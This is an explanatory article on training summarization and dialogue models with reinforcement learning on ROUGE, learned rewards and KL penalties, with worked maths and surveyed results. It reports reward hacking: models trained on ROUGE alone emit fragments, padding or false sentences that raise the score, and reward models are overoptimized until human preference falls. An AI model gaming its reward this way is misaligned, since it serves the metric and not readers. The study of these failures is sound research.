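# Training summarization and dialogue models on ROUGE, embedding-similarity and factual-consistency scores

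## What does it mean to train a text generator on an automatic score?

Training a text generator on an automatic score means using a program to grade the generator's outputs, then adjusting the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The generator is a neural network that produces text word by word. In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is the policy and the grade is the reward. Since 2015, researchers have applied the method to summarization, dialogue, translation and image captioning.

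Automatic scores are appealing because they save human effort. According to Lin's 2004 paper *ROUGE*, which introduced the field's standard score, even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a US government-sponsored comparison of summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours. Human grading is even less practical for training, which needs a grade for every output the generator tries. But a program can grade only what it can compute, and a generator may learn to raise its score in ways that don't help a reader.

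### Tasks and datasets

A summarization system turns a document into a shorter text that keeps the main points. Extractive systems do this by copying sentences or phrases from the source, while abstractive systems write new wording. Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that copying is simple and tends to give grammatical sentences. Abstractive systems can paraphrase and bring in outside knowledge. The two types overlap in practice, because many abstractive models include a mechanism for copying source words and some use it heavily. A dialogue response generator takes the conversation so far, sometimes with a document to draw on, and produces the next turn.

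Three datasets come up again and again:

- CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with summaries of a few sentences; the version that Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* has 287,113 training pairs, with articles averaging 632 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summaries 53.
- XSum, which Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and about 83% of the two-word sequences in those summaries are absent from the article, against about 54% for CNN and DailyMail.
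- Reddit TL;DR holds some 3 million posts with summaries by the people who posted them, of which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept 123,169 after filtering for quality and length.

### How ROUGE counts

ROUGE compares an output with a reference summary, that is, one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Each count yields three numbers:

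precision = matches ÷ number of units in the output

recall = matches ÷ number of units in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The units are words for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and word pairs for ROUGE-2. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Later papers mostly report F1, which is also lowered by unmatched words in the output.

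Suppose the reference is "the storm closed the old bridge on monday" (eight words) and a system writes "the old bridge closed after the storm" (seven words). Six words match: "the" twice, "old", "bridge", "closed" and "storm". The output has six adjacent word pairs and the reference has seven. They share three of these pairs, "the old", "old bridge" and "the storm". The longest common subsequence has three words, such as "the old bridge".

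| Score | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 0.40 |

The output is a fair paraphrase that drops the day. A false sentence, "the storm closed the old school on monday", scores 0.88 on ROUGE-1, 0.71 on ROUGE-2 and 0.88 on ROUGE-L, well above the true sentence on all three. It scores this high because only one noun is wrong, and ROUGE doesn't measure how much that noun changes the meaning.

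Several ROUGE scores exist because they differ in how sensitive they are to word order. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2, since each shares one pair of adjacent words with the reference, but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50. In the slides that accompanied the paper, Lin described ROUGE with sequences longer than one word as an estimate of fluency. It is a loose estimate, because an output can contain many matching pairs and still break off in the middle of a sentence.

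A ROUGE score means little unless the reader knows which dataset it comes from. Paulus and colleagues report that copying the first three sentences of the article gets an average ROUGE-1 of 39.2 on CNN/DailyMail, with scores multiplied by 100, as is usual in papers. Narayan and colleagues found that copying the first sentence gets 16.3 on XSum, on the same scale.

Other automatic scores are meant to capture more than exact word matches. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their contextual embeddings, the vectors a language model computes for words in context, so a synonym can raise the score. An entailment scorer is a classifier that estimates whether a source text implies an output. A question-answering scorer generates questions about one text and checks whether the other gives the same answers.

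### Why supervised training seemed insufficient

The ordinary way to train a generator is maximum-likelihood training. For a source x and a reference y\* with words y\*₁ to y\*ₙ, it minimizes

L_ml = − Σₜ log p(y\*ₜ | y\*₁, …, y\*ₜ₋₁, x)

At each position, the model receives the preceding words of the reference and learns to give the next reference word a high probability. Nearly every system trained on an automatic score starts from a model trained this way.

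In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two problems with training a model to predict the next word of human text. One, which they called exposure bias, is that the model continues only human text during training but continues its own text in use. A bad word early on can therefore leave it in a situation that never came up in training, and errors accumulate. One fix is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference words as targets, but those targets can stop fitting the text so far. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is "walk", so the model is trained to write "I took a walk walk".

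Their second complaint was that researchers trained on one quantity and tested on another. L_ml grades single words against a single reference, whereas ROUGE grades the whole output. Paulus and colleagues add that a document has many valid summaries, with different phrasings and sentence orders. ROUGE tolerates some of that variety and L_ml does not. Nor does L_ml separate serious errors from trivial ones: Stiennon and colleagues point out that it makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. (On the evidence of the bridge and the school, ROUGE hardly does either.)

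Gradient descent cannot directly maximize the ROUGE score of a model's output. It requires a measure of how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, but ROUGE is computed from the words the model outputs, and a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves those words unchanged. The score stays flat, then jumps when a word changes. Training can instead use the average ROUGE over outputs sampled at random from the model, as Lemberger (2020) explains in *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Summarization*. A small change in the parameters makes every possible summary slightly more or less probable, so this average changes smoothly and has a useful gradient.

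### From a score to a gradient

Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a whole output y, and r(y) for its reward. The average reward is Σ p(y) r(y), summed over all possible outputs. Only p depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇ Σ p(y) r(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's outputs, so a program can estimate it by drawing one output, scoring it, and multiplying the score by the gradient of the output's log probability. This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. It never differentiates the reward, so it works with any score.

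A gradient estimate from a single drawn output is noisy. ROUGE is also never negative, so raw REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every output it draws, including bad ones, though by different amounts. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward helps with both problems, making the multiplier r(y) − b. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) shows why this is valid. The subtracted term averages to b × Σ ∇p(y), which is b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. As long as b does not depend on the drawn output, subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen b makes the estimate much less noisy.

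Ranzato and colleagues introduced sequence-level reinforcement learning to this problem. They trained a model to write a newspaper headline from an article's first sentence. REINFORCE from a random start never converged in a reasonable time, which is unsurprising given that a ten-word headline from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰ possible forms. So they began with a maximum-likelihood model, applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each headline, and extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole headline. They estimated the baseline with a small regression trained alongside the model. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22.

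Ranzato and colleagues also measured BLEU, the standard overlap score in translation, which emphasizes precision, whereas their ROUGE-2 measured only recall. The model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the supervised model's 8.16. Training on BLEU raised both scores, to 9.32 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE-2. They took these figures as a reason to train on whatever metric the test will use. But the figures are equally consistent with the larger ROUGE gain from training on ROUGE being partly specific to that metric, perhaps because a recall score doesn't penalize superfluous words.

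Rennie and colleagues then removed the need to learn a baseline at all. For each input, their method produces two outputs. One is a sample yˢ, drawn word by word at random according to the policy's probabilities. The other is the greedy output ŷ, made by taking the most probable word at every step, as the system would do in actual use. The greedy output's reward serves as the baseline, hence the name self-critical training. Put b = r(ŷ), flip the sign because optimizers minimize, and the loss is

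L = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σₜ log p(yˢₜ | yˢ₁, …, yˢₜ₋₁, x)

The method raised the best published result on CIDEr, the main score for image captions, from 104.9 to 114.7. Paulus and colleagues then applied it to long summaries, with ROUGE-L as the reward.

Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.40 and the sample scores 0.45, so the bracket is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. If the policy gives the sample a log probability of −20, the loss is −0.05 × −20 = 1.0. Gradient descent lowers the loss by raising the log probability. At −18 the loss would be 0.9, and the sample would be about seven times as likely as before. If the sample had scored 0.30 instead, the bracket would be +0.10 and the loss −2.0. Gradient descent would then make the sample less likely, since lowering the log probability to −22 reduces the loss to −2.2. If the two summaries score the same, the bracket is zero and the update doesn't change the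 policy.

The bracketed term is a single number for the entire output, and it multiplies the log probability of every word. If a sample scores higher than the greedy output, training reinforces all of it, even a stray fragment that follows an excellent sentence. Rennie and colleagues tried finer variants that grade each word by letting the greedy procedure finish the sentence from that point, but these brought no significant further gain on captions. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline with a different one and got better performance without extra computation.

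### Limiting the drift: the KL penalty

Everything so far assumes that a higher reward means a better text. The standard objection is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which tracks quality may stop doing so once it becomes the target. The original validation of ROUGE is weak evidence that the score still tracks quality in systems trained to raise it. Lin correlated each system's average ROUGE score with its average content score from human judges, and the correlation for ROUGE-2 reached 0.99 on the 2002 single-document task. But those systems competed between 2001 and 2003, before the ROUGE package was released, so their builders are very unlikely to have tuned them to it.

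One common precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward was a model trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer, replaced the plain reward r with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy under training, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy makes a summary 20 times as probable as π₀ did, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.05 the penalty lowers the summary's reward by 0.15. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is why the term is called the KL penalty.

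According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose applies equally to an entailment scorer, which is also a trained model and can also be given text unlike its training data.

The penalty does not fix a faulty reward. The same team trained policies with a range of values of β and asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgments. So β has to be chosen using evidence other than the reward, and in that experiment human readers were needed to find where the useful range ended.

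### Best-of-N and GRPO

Best-of-N needs no training. The system samples N outputs for the same input, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores, so the method is a convenient way to study which outputs a metric scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues used it this way to compare ROUGE with their reward models. Choosing the best of N by ROUGE requires a reference summary, which a new document doesn't have. A factual-consistency scorer that compares the output with its source needs no reference, so developers can use it for best-of-N in a finished product.

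Since 2024 much reinforcement learning for language models has used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. It is an online method, meaning that the outputs it learns from come from the policy as training proceeds and not from a fixed collection. The then-standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO does without it. For each input the policy produces a group of outputs, and each output's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

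Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four summaries of one article receive rewards of 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.061, so the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. The update makes the last two summaries more likely and the first less likely, and the second contributes nothing. Every word in an output receives that output's advantage, as in self-critical training. A clipping rule taken from PPO removes the incentive to move a word's probability far from its previous value in one step. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups are large because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt.

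Because of the division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be practically the same if the differences in the example were a hundred times smaller, with rewards of 0.399, 0.400, 0.4005 and 0.4005. This matters more for a score like ROUGE than for a right-or-wrong mark in mathematics. If four summaries are equally good but a stray article or comma makes their scores differ slightly, the policy gets as strong a push as it would from a real difference in quality.

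The original GRPO keeps a KL penalty but moves it from the reward to the loss, with a weight of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same method for a large general-purpose model. Recent work treats the penalty as optional. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO with a KL weight that may be zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the term. Both train on mathematics, where a program checks the answer against a known solution. Summaries can't be checked this way, and a team that uses GRPO with a ROUGE or entailment reward but no KL term removes one of the few restraints on a policy that has begun to exploit its scorer.

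## Why did training on ROUGE alone make summaries unreadable?

In the clearest early case, Paulus and colleagues trained one summarizer in three ways. The summarizer was a recurrent network that could either generate a word or copy one from the article. The first version was trained only with maximum likelihood. The other two started from its parameters and continued with self-critical training on ROUGE-L, one with the reinforcement-learning loss alone and the other with a mixed loss that also included some of the maximum-likelihood loss.

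Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles. They saw each article side by side with its reference summary and the systems' summaries, without knowing which summary was which. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article).

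| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

People gave the lowest ratings to the model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores. Its relevance ratings fell along with its readability ratings, even though ROUGE is supposed to measure content, but raters may mark broken text down on every question. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and ROUGE-1 by 2.9, but raised ROUGE-2, which depends on adjacent words, by only 0.9. On a second dataset, abstracts from the New York Times, it raised all three scores by about 3 points, but the human ratings cover only CNN/DailyMail.

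One of the articles is about Jenson Button, a racing driver whose car failed before the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary from the model trained on ROUGE alone opens with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. Then it breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with "In" and "And" as separate sentences. This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary, which has mostly complete sentences. According to Paulus and colleagues, short, truncated sentences towards the end were the most common readability problem for the model trained on ROUGE alone.

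### When a fragment raises the score

Suppose an output has c words, the reference has r words, and m words match. Precision is m/c and recall is m/r, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2m ÷ (c + r)

Now add k words to the output, of which j are new matches. The score becomes 2(m + j) ÷ (c + k + r). This is higher than before if (m + j)(c + r) > m(c + r + k). Cancelling the common term leaves j(c + r) > mk, or

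j/k > m ÷ (c + r) = F1/2

So adding words raises the score whenever the fraction of added words that match is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, the score rises if more than one in five of the added words match.

A 50-word summary that shares 20 words with a 50-word reference has an F1 of 40/100 = 0.40. Adding a five-word fragment with two new matches raises the score to 44/105 = 0.42. With one new match the score stays at 0.40, and with none it drops to 0.38. Two in five of the summary's original words match, so the added words can match half as often without lowering the score, whether or not they form a sentence.

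Conversely, deleting words raises F1 if the fraction of them that match is less than F1/2. This is probably why the sentences break off. If the first three words of a sentence are likely to match and the rest are not, stopping after the third word scores best.

The Button summary shows how much fragments can raise a ROUGE score. If we count hyphenated words as two and ignore word endings, the two good sentences in the printed text have 28 words and share 14 of them with the 61-word reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.31. The remaining 25 words include 16 matches and raise the score to 0.53. (The published figure is 0.50, presumably because the scored text had placeholders in place of names.) Although Button never started the race, every word of "Button has out-qualified" and "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" matches, because the reference reports that Lewis Hamilton did these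 things.

The last eight words, from "The race" onwards, didn't help. They contain only one match, and without them the score would be 0.55. But a policy doesn't have the reference for a new article, so it can only learn which words tend to match. Names from the article and small words like "in" and "and" often do. The actual reward was ROUGE-L, for which m is the length of the longest common subsequence, so a new word counts only if it extends the match in the right order. The break-even rule is otherwise the same.

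Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. Those summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The change in reward may explain why the faults were different. Each jump between fragments creates a word pair that is unlikely to appear in the reference, so a long unbroken passage scores better under ROUGE-2 than a string of fragments. At a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.16, about what these models get, continuing the passage raises the score if more than about one in twelve of the new word pairs matches the reference. The reward therefore does little to make the model stop before the length limit.

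### How much of a ROUGE gain is length?

Grammatical padding can also raise F1. In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), four simple or existing systems produced CNN/DailyMail summaries of various lengths. As the summaries grew, F1 rose steeply at first, then slowly declined, and beyond 100 words no system improved on its own shorter summaries. Researchers had replaced recall with F1 to penalize long summaries, but F1 does so only at lengths that few neural summarizers reach.

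Sun and colleagues then compared 16 published systems and baselines, whose summaries averaged from 43 to 85 words. Over that range of lengths, the ROUGE-1 score of a program that picks sentences from the article at random rises from 24.5 to 29.6. This fits the break-even rule. With references of about 55 words, the 42 extra words add roughly nine matches, or one for every five words, and one for every seven would be enough to raise the score.

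One proposed correction for length divides a system's ROUGE score by the score of random summaries of the same average length. This changes some rankings. Taking the first three sentences of the article scores 40.1 with 85 words, while a neural model scores 39.2 with 62 words. After the division, the neural model leads 1.40 to 1.35.

A length effect of 5 points is larger than the gain Paulus and colleagues got from the ROUGE reward, which raised ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points. They don't report average output lengths for their three models, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from a change in length.

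Human evaluations that ask only how informative a summary is will also tend to favour systems that write longer summaries, as ROUGE does. When Sun and colleagues showed people the opening sentences of news articles, cut off at a maximum of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words, ratings of informativeness rose steadily with length, from 4.13 to 5.22 on a 7-point scale. Ratings of verbosity followed no clear pattern.

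### Two early repairs

The first repair was the mixed loss in the table:

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

The reasoning was that ROUGE measures overlap with a reference, while the maximum-likelihood loss trains a language model, which captures whether text reads naturally. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984 and describe it as compensating for the different magnitudes of the two losses. The maximum-likelihood term therefore has more influence than its small weight suggests. In L_ml, the log probability of each word is multiplied by 1 (ignoring the sign). In L_rl, it is multiplied by the difference in reward between the sampled and greedy summaries, which might be 0.05.

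That explains only part of it. A weight of about 0.95 would balance multipliers of 1 and 0.05, but at 0.9984 the reinforcement-learning push on a word is still some 30 times stronger than the supervised one. The supervised term probably works despite its small size because it is consistent. The reinforcement-learning push changes sign depending on whether a sample beats the greedy output, so much of it cancels out. The supervised term always pushes towards well-formed text, and it is the only part of the training that does so when the reward is ROUGE alone.

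The mixed model got the best ratings of the three on both questions. But it kept less than half of the ROUGE-L gain, and its summaries could still be inaccurate. Its Button summary, which scored 44.00, contains the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is false and barely makes sense.

Other researchers soon adopted the mixed loss. Jiang and Bansal (2018), in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, used it with the same weight of 0.9984 on a different network, citing the poor fluency that came from training on ROUGE alone. Adding reinforcement learning to their baseline raised ROUGE-1 from 39.22 to 39.59.

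The other fix was to stop using the reward to train word choice. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (Chen and Bansal, 2018) uses an extractor to pick sentences from the article and an abstractor to shorten and rephrase each one. Both first get ordinary supervised training. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the extractor, while the abstractor stays frozen.

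Each time the extractor picks a sentence, the abstractor rewrites it, and the reward is the ROUGE-L F1 between the rewritten sentence and the corresponding sentence of the reference. The extractor can also choose to stop, which earns the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Because the extractor selects only whole sentences, it can't produce a fragment like "Lewis Hamilton has", and it gets no direct reward for sentences beyond the number in the reference.

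Reinforcement learning raised this system's ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04, and a final step that removes repetition raised it to 40.88. Chen and Bansal had three people compare its summaries of 100 articles with those of an earlier copying model by See and colleagues. Their system won 133 votes to 128 on readability, with 39 ties, and 137 to 120 on relevance, with 43 ties. Both margins are small enough to be chance. The readability result is reassuring, because a policy that produced fragments would have lost badly. But it doesn't show that the ROUGE reward improved anything for readers, because the raters didn't compare the system with its own version from before reinforcement learning.

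### What changed with pretrained models

From about 2019, researchers built summarizers on large pretrained models such as BART, PEGASUS and T5, which had already learned to write fluent text from large text collections. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) took a PEGASUS model with supervised training on each of nine datasets and continued training it with a ROUGE-L reward and a mixed loss. They tried two variants of the reinforcement-learning loss. One updates the model only when the sampled summary scores higher than the greedy one, so it never lowers the probability of an acceptable summary. The other compares two or three candidates and shifts probability towards those with higher rewards.

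Most scores rose a little. With full training data, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.58 to 40.88 at best on CNN/DailyMail and from 41.52 to 42.93 on XSum, while scores fell for a few combinations of method and dataset. The example summaries in the paper consist of complete sentences, but Parnell and colleagues report only automatic scores. The ROUGE-L gains on CNN/DailyMail were largest where the reference was long, up to 6.2 points for references over 100 tokens. Parnell and colleagues attribute this to supervised models cutting long summaries short, which would mean that part of the gain came from writing longer summaries.

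Their tuning runs show how much training depended on the likelihood term. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail collapsed to 3.50 with nine tenths of the weight on the reinforcement-learning loss, but was 35.56 with one tenth. (Their γ is the weight on the likelihood loss, the reverse of the earlier convention.) Unlike with the Button fragments, where the reward rose as the text got worse, the reward itself collapsed here, which points to unstable training rather than exploitation. The tuning runs used plain REINFORCE, a single random seed and one article per update. When training lasted only 2,000 steps, ROUGE-1 stayed between 39 and 41 for every weighting they tried.

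*BRIO*, a 2022 method by Liu, Liu and colleagues, trains on ROUGE without reinforcement learning. A pretrained model writes several candidate summaries of an article, and a program ranks them by ROUGE. A contrastive loss then trains the model to give higher-ranked candidates a higher probability per word, by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 44.29 to 47.78, a bigger gain than the reinforcement learning reward produced in 2017. The candidates all come from a model that already writes well, so the ranking is mostly between fluent summaries. Liu and colleagues still needed the likelihood loss, because a model trained on the contrastive loss alone could rank summaries but could no longer write them.

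BRIO wrote coherent sentences and set a ROUGE record, but annotators in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) clearly preferred summaries from GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, on both CNN and BBC articles. BRIO's CNN summaries were highly extractive and full of names, dates and percentages, like the references it was trained on. The models differed in much more than the use of ROUGE, so the result is stronger evidence about the references as a training target than about the ranking loss.

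The best evidence from human raters on reinforcement learning for pretrained summarizers comes from Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues' *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). They trained T5-base (220 million parameters) on six language tasks and GPT-2, a smaller model, on a seventh, with a separate run for each automatic reward and a KL penalty in every run. They judged CNN/DailyMail not easy to exploit under these conditions. On that dataset, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone, both on automatic scores and in human ratings of quality and fluency. However, the results average over models trained on different rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of ROUGE.

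In a test with GPT-2 on film reviews, where the reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment, removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the reward from 0.60 to 0.84. Perplexity also rose from 33.8 to 41.9, meaning the text became less probable under a separate language model. The penalty doesn't help much if the starting model is bad at the task. On two other tasks, one of them writing a sentence from a list of words, models that began without supervised training learned to repeat parts of the input. Ramamurthy and colleagues fixed this by giving the model supervised training first and measuring the penalty from there.

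More recently, *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained models to answer questions about recorded speech, with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L as the reward. The choice hardly mattered. The three models' ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.3 points of each other, at about 69, although each model beat the other two on the score it was trained on. It is also harder to raise the score by padding on this task, since at an F1 of 0.69 more than a third of the added words have to match the reference.

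Results are worse for long answers, which are closer to summaries. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE-L as the reward for training two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model that already follows instructions. The tasks included explaining things to Reddit users and following written instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. After training, the average grade fell from 3.59 to 3.37 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 3.21 to 2.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

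Human raters saw no such decline in the larger model. Its average rating rose from 3.21 to 3.31 on 150 prompts, though the raters were four of the paper's authors, who rated the answers without seeing the model names. No human rated the smaller model, in which GPT-4 had found the bigger drop. Li and colleagues describe generic and sometimes repetitive answers rather than broken sentences. For example, when asked to categorize several AI technologies, the model defined each one instead. The answers did not get longer. But the reward rose by only about 0.05 during training, so this was a mild test of what a model will do to raise ROUGE.

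In the same experiment, supervised training on the reference answers did far worse than the ROUGE reward, with a human rating of 1.93. This reverses the 2017 result, where supervised training gave the more readable text. Qwen could already write good answers, while many of the references were casual Reddit posts. Supervised training taught the model to imitate the references word by word. The ROUGE reward changed it much less, with a KL penalty keeping it close to its starting point.

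## Do people prefer summaries with higher ROUGE scores?

When people compare summaries of the same text, they prefer the one with the higher ROUGE score only slightly more often than chance. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each article had a reference summary and one summary from each of four neural systems, two of them from Paulus and colleagues. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1.

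Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of its group of five. For each automatic score, they checked how many of the summaries it classified as good met this definition. They also computed the Spearman correlation between scores and ratings, which is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with ratings | Share of "good" picks that were good |
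|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 41% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.311 | 41% |
| Reward learned from ratings | 0.505 | 56% |

So most of the summaries that ROUGE picked were not good. At most two summaries in five can be good by this definition (ties aside), so picking at random could find a good one up to 40% of the time, about as often as ROUGE did (39%). The share of good summaries was probably below 40%, though, since some articles will have had fewer than two that reached 0.5. The positive correlations also suggest that ROUGE does somewhat better than random.

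The learned reward is a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. It reads the article and the summary and needs no reference. Training adjusts it so that, for two summaries a and b of an article,

P(a is better than b) = exp(rₐ) ÷ (exp(rₐ) + exp(r_b))

matches the raters' ordering. The result of 0.505 is for summaries held out from training. However, these came from the same systems as the training summaries, so the network may have gained something by learning to recognize a system that raters disliked. And 44% of its picks were still wrong.

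### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

A correlation of 0.29 can be consistent with the 0.99 that Lin reported, because the two studies correlated different things. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) describes both calculations. A system-level correlation, which is what Lin reported, averages each system's scores over all the documents, then compares those averages with the systems' average human ratings. A summary-level correlation compares scores with ratings among the summaries of each document, then averages the resulting correlations over all the documents.

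A summary's ROUGE score on any one article depends a lot on luck, which averaging over many articles removes. The reference is one person's choice of what to include and how to word it, and people choose differently, so a good summary that covers different points from the reference gets a low score. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences, but on average only 0.6 of a sentence per article was marked by three or more people.

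Suppose system A is better than system B by enough to raise its expected ROUGE score by 2 points, and chance independently shifts each summary's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On one article, the chance difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so A's summary scores higher only about 56% of the time. Over 1,000 articles, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to about 0.45 points, so A will almost certainly have the higher average score.

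Even at system level, ROUGE is much less reliable when the systems' scores are close. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. For these pairs, the best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment was near 0. Kryściński and colleagues compared 13 neural systems on 100 articles and found a rank correlation of about 0.3 between ROUGE and ratings of relevance. Scoring against ten references instead of one didn't raise the correlation.

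Reinforcement learning methods such as self-critical training and GRPO use ROUGE to compare outputs for the same input, which is where it works worst. But training also averages over thousands of articles, and random errors that favour a bad summary on one article will tend to favour a good one on another. Random errors therefore mostly make training slower, and Böhm and colleagues are a little too quick to conclude that ROUGE severely misleads the policy. Errors that go in the same direction every time, such as higher scores for longer summaries, are more harmful because averaging does not remove them.

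### Training on ratings instead of ROUGE

Böhm and colleagues then trained Chen and Bansal's system with their learned reward in place of ROUGE. In this system, reinforcement learning adjusts only the part that picks sentences. Three people rated the two versions' summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3, considering faithfulness, grammar, content and concision.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
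|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Each version scored higher on the measure it was trained for, or something close to it. Twenty articles and three raters are very few, but a split of 15 articles to 3, with 2 ties, is unlikely to be chance. Length probably doesn't explain the result. Böhm and colleagues stopped the learned-reward version at 1.2 times the length of the reference because the original system's summaries were about that long. Six summaries from the ROUGE-reward version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the learned-reward version.

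Neither reward could do much to prevent false statements, because the part of the system that rewrites sentences stayed fixed. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time, after his opponent Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

In a separate test of three systems that only copy sentences from the article, five people rated summaries of 30 articles. The higher a system's ROUGE-1 score (39.6, 40.0 and 41.5), the lower its human rating (2.52, 2.27 and 1.66). The top-rated system used the learned reward, but it also got a bonus for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. Readers of news summaries tend to like those sentences, so the system's high rating can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

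### Selecting harder for ROUGE

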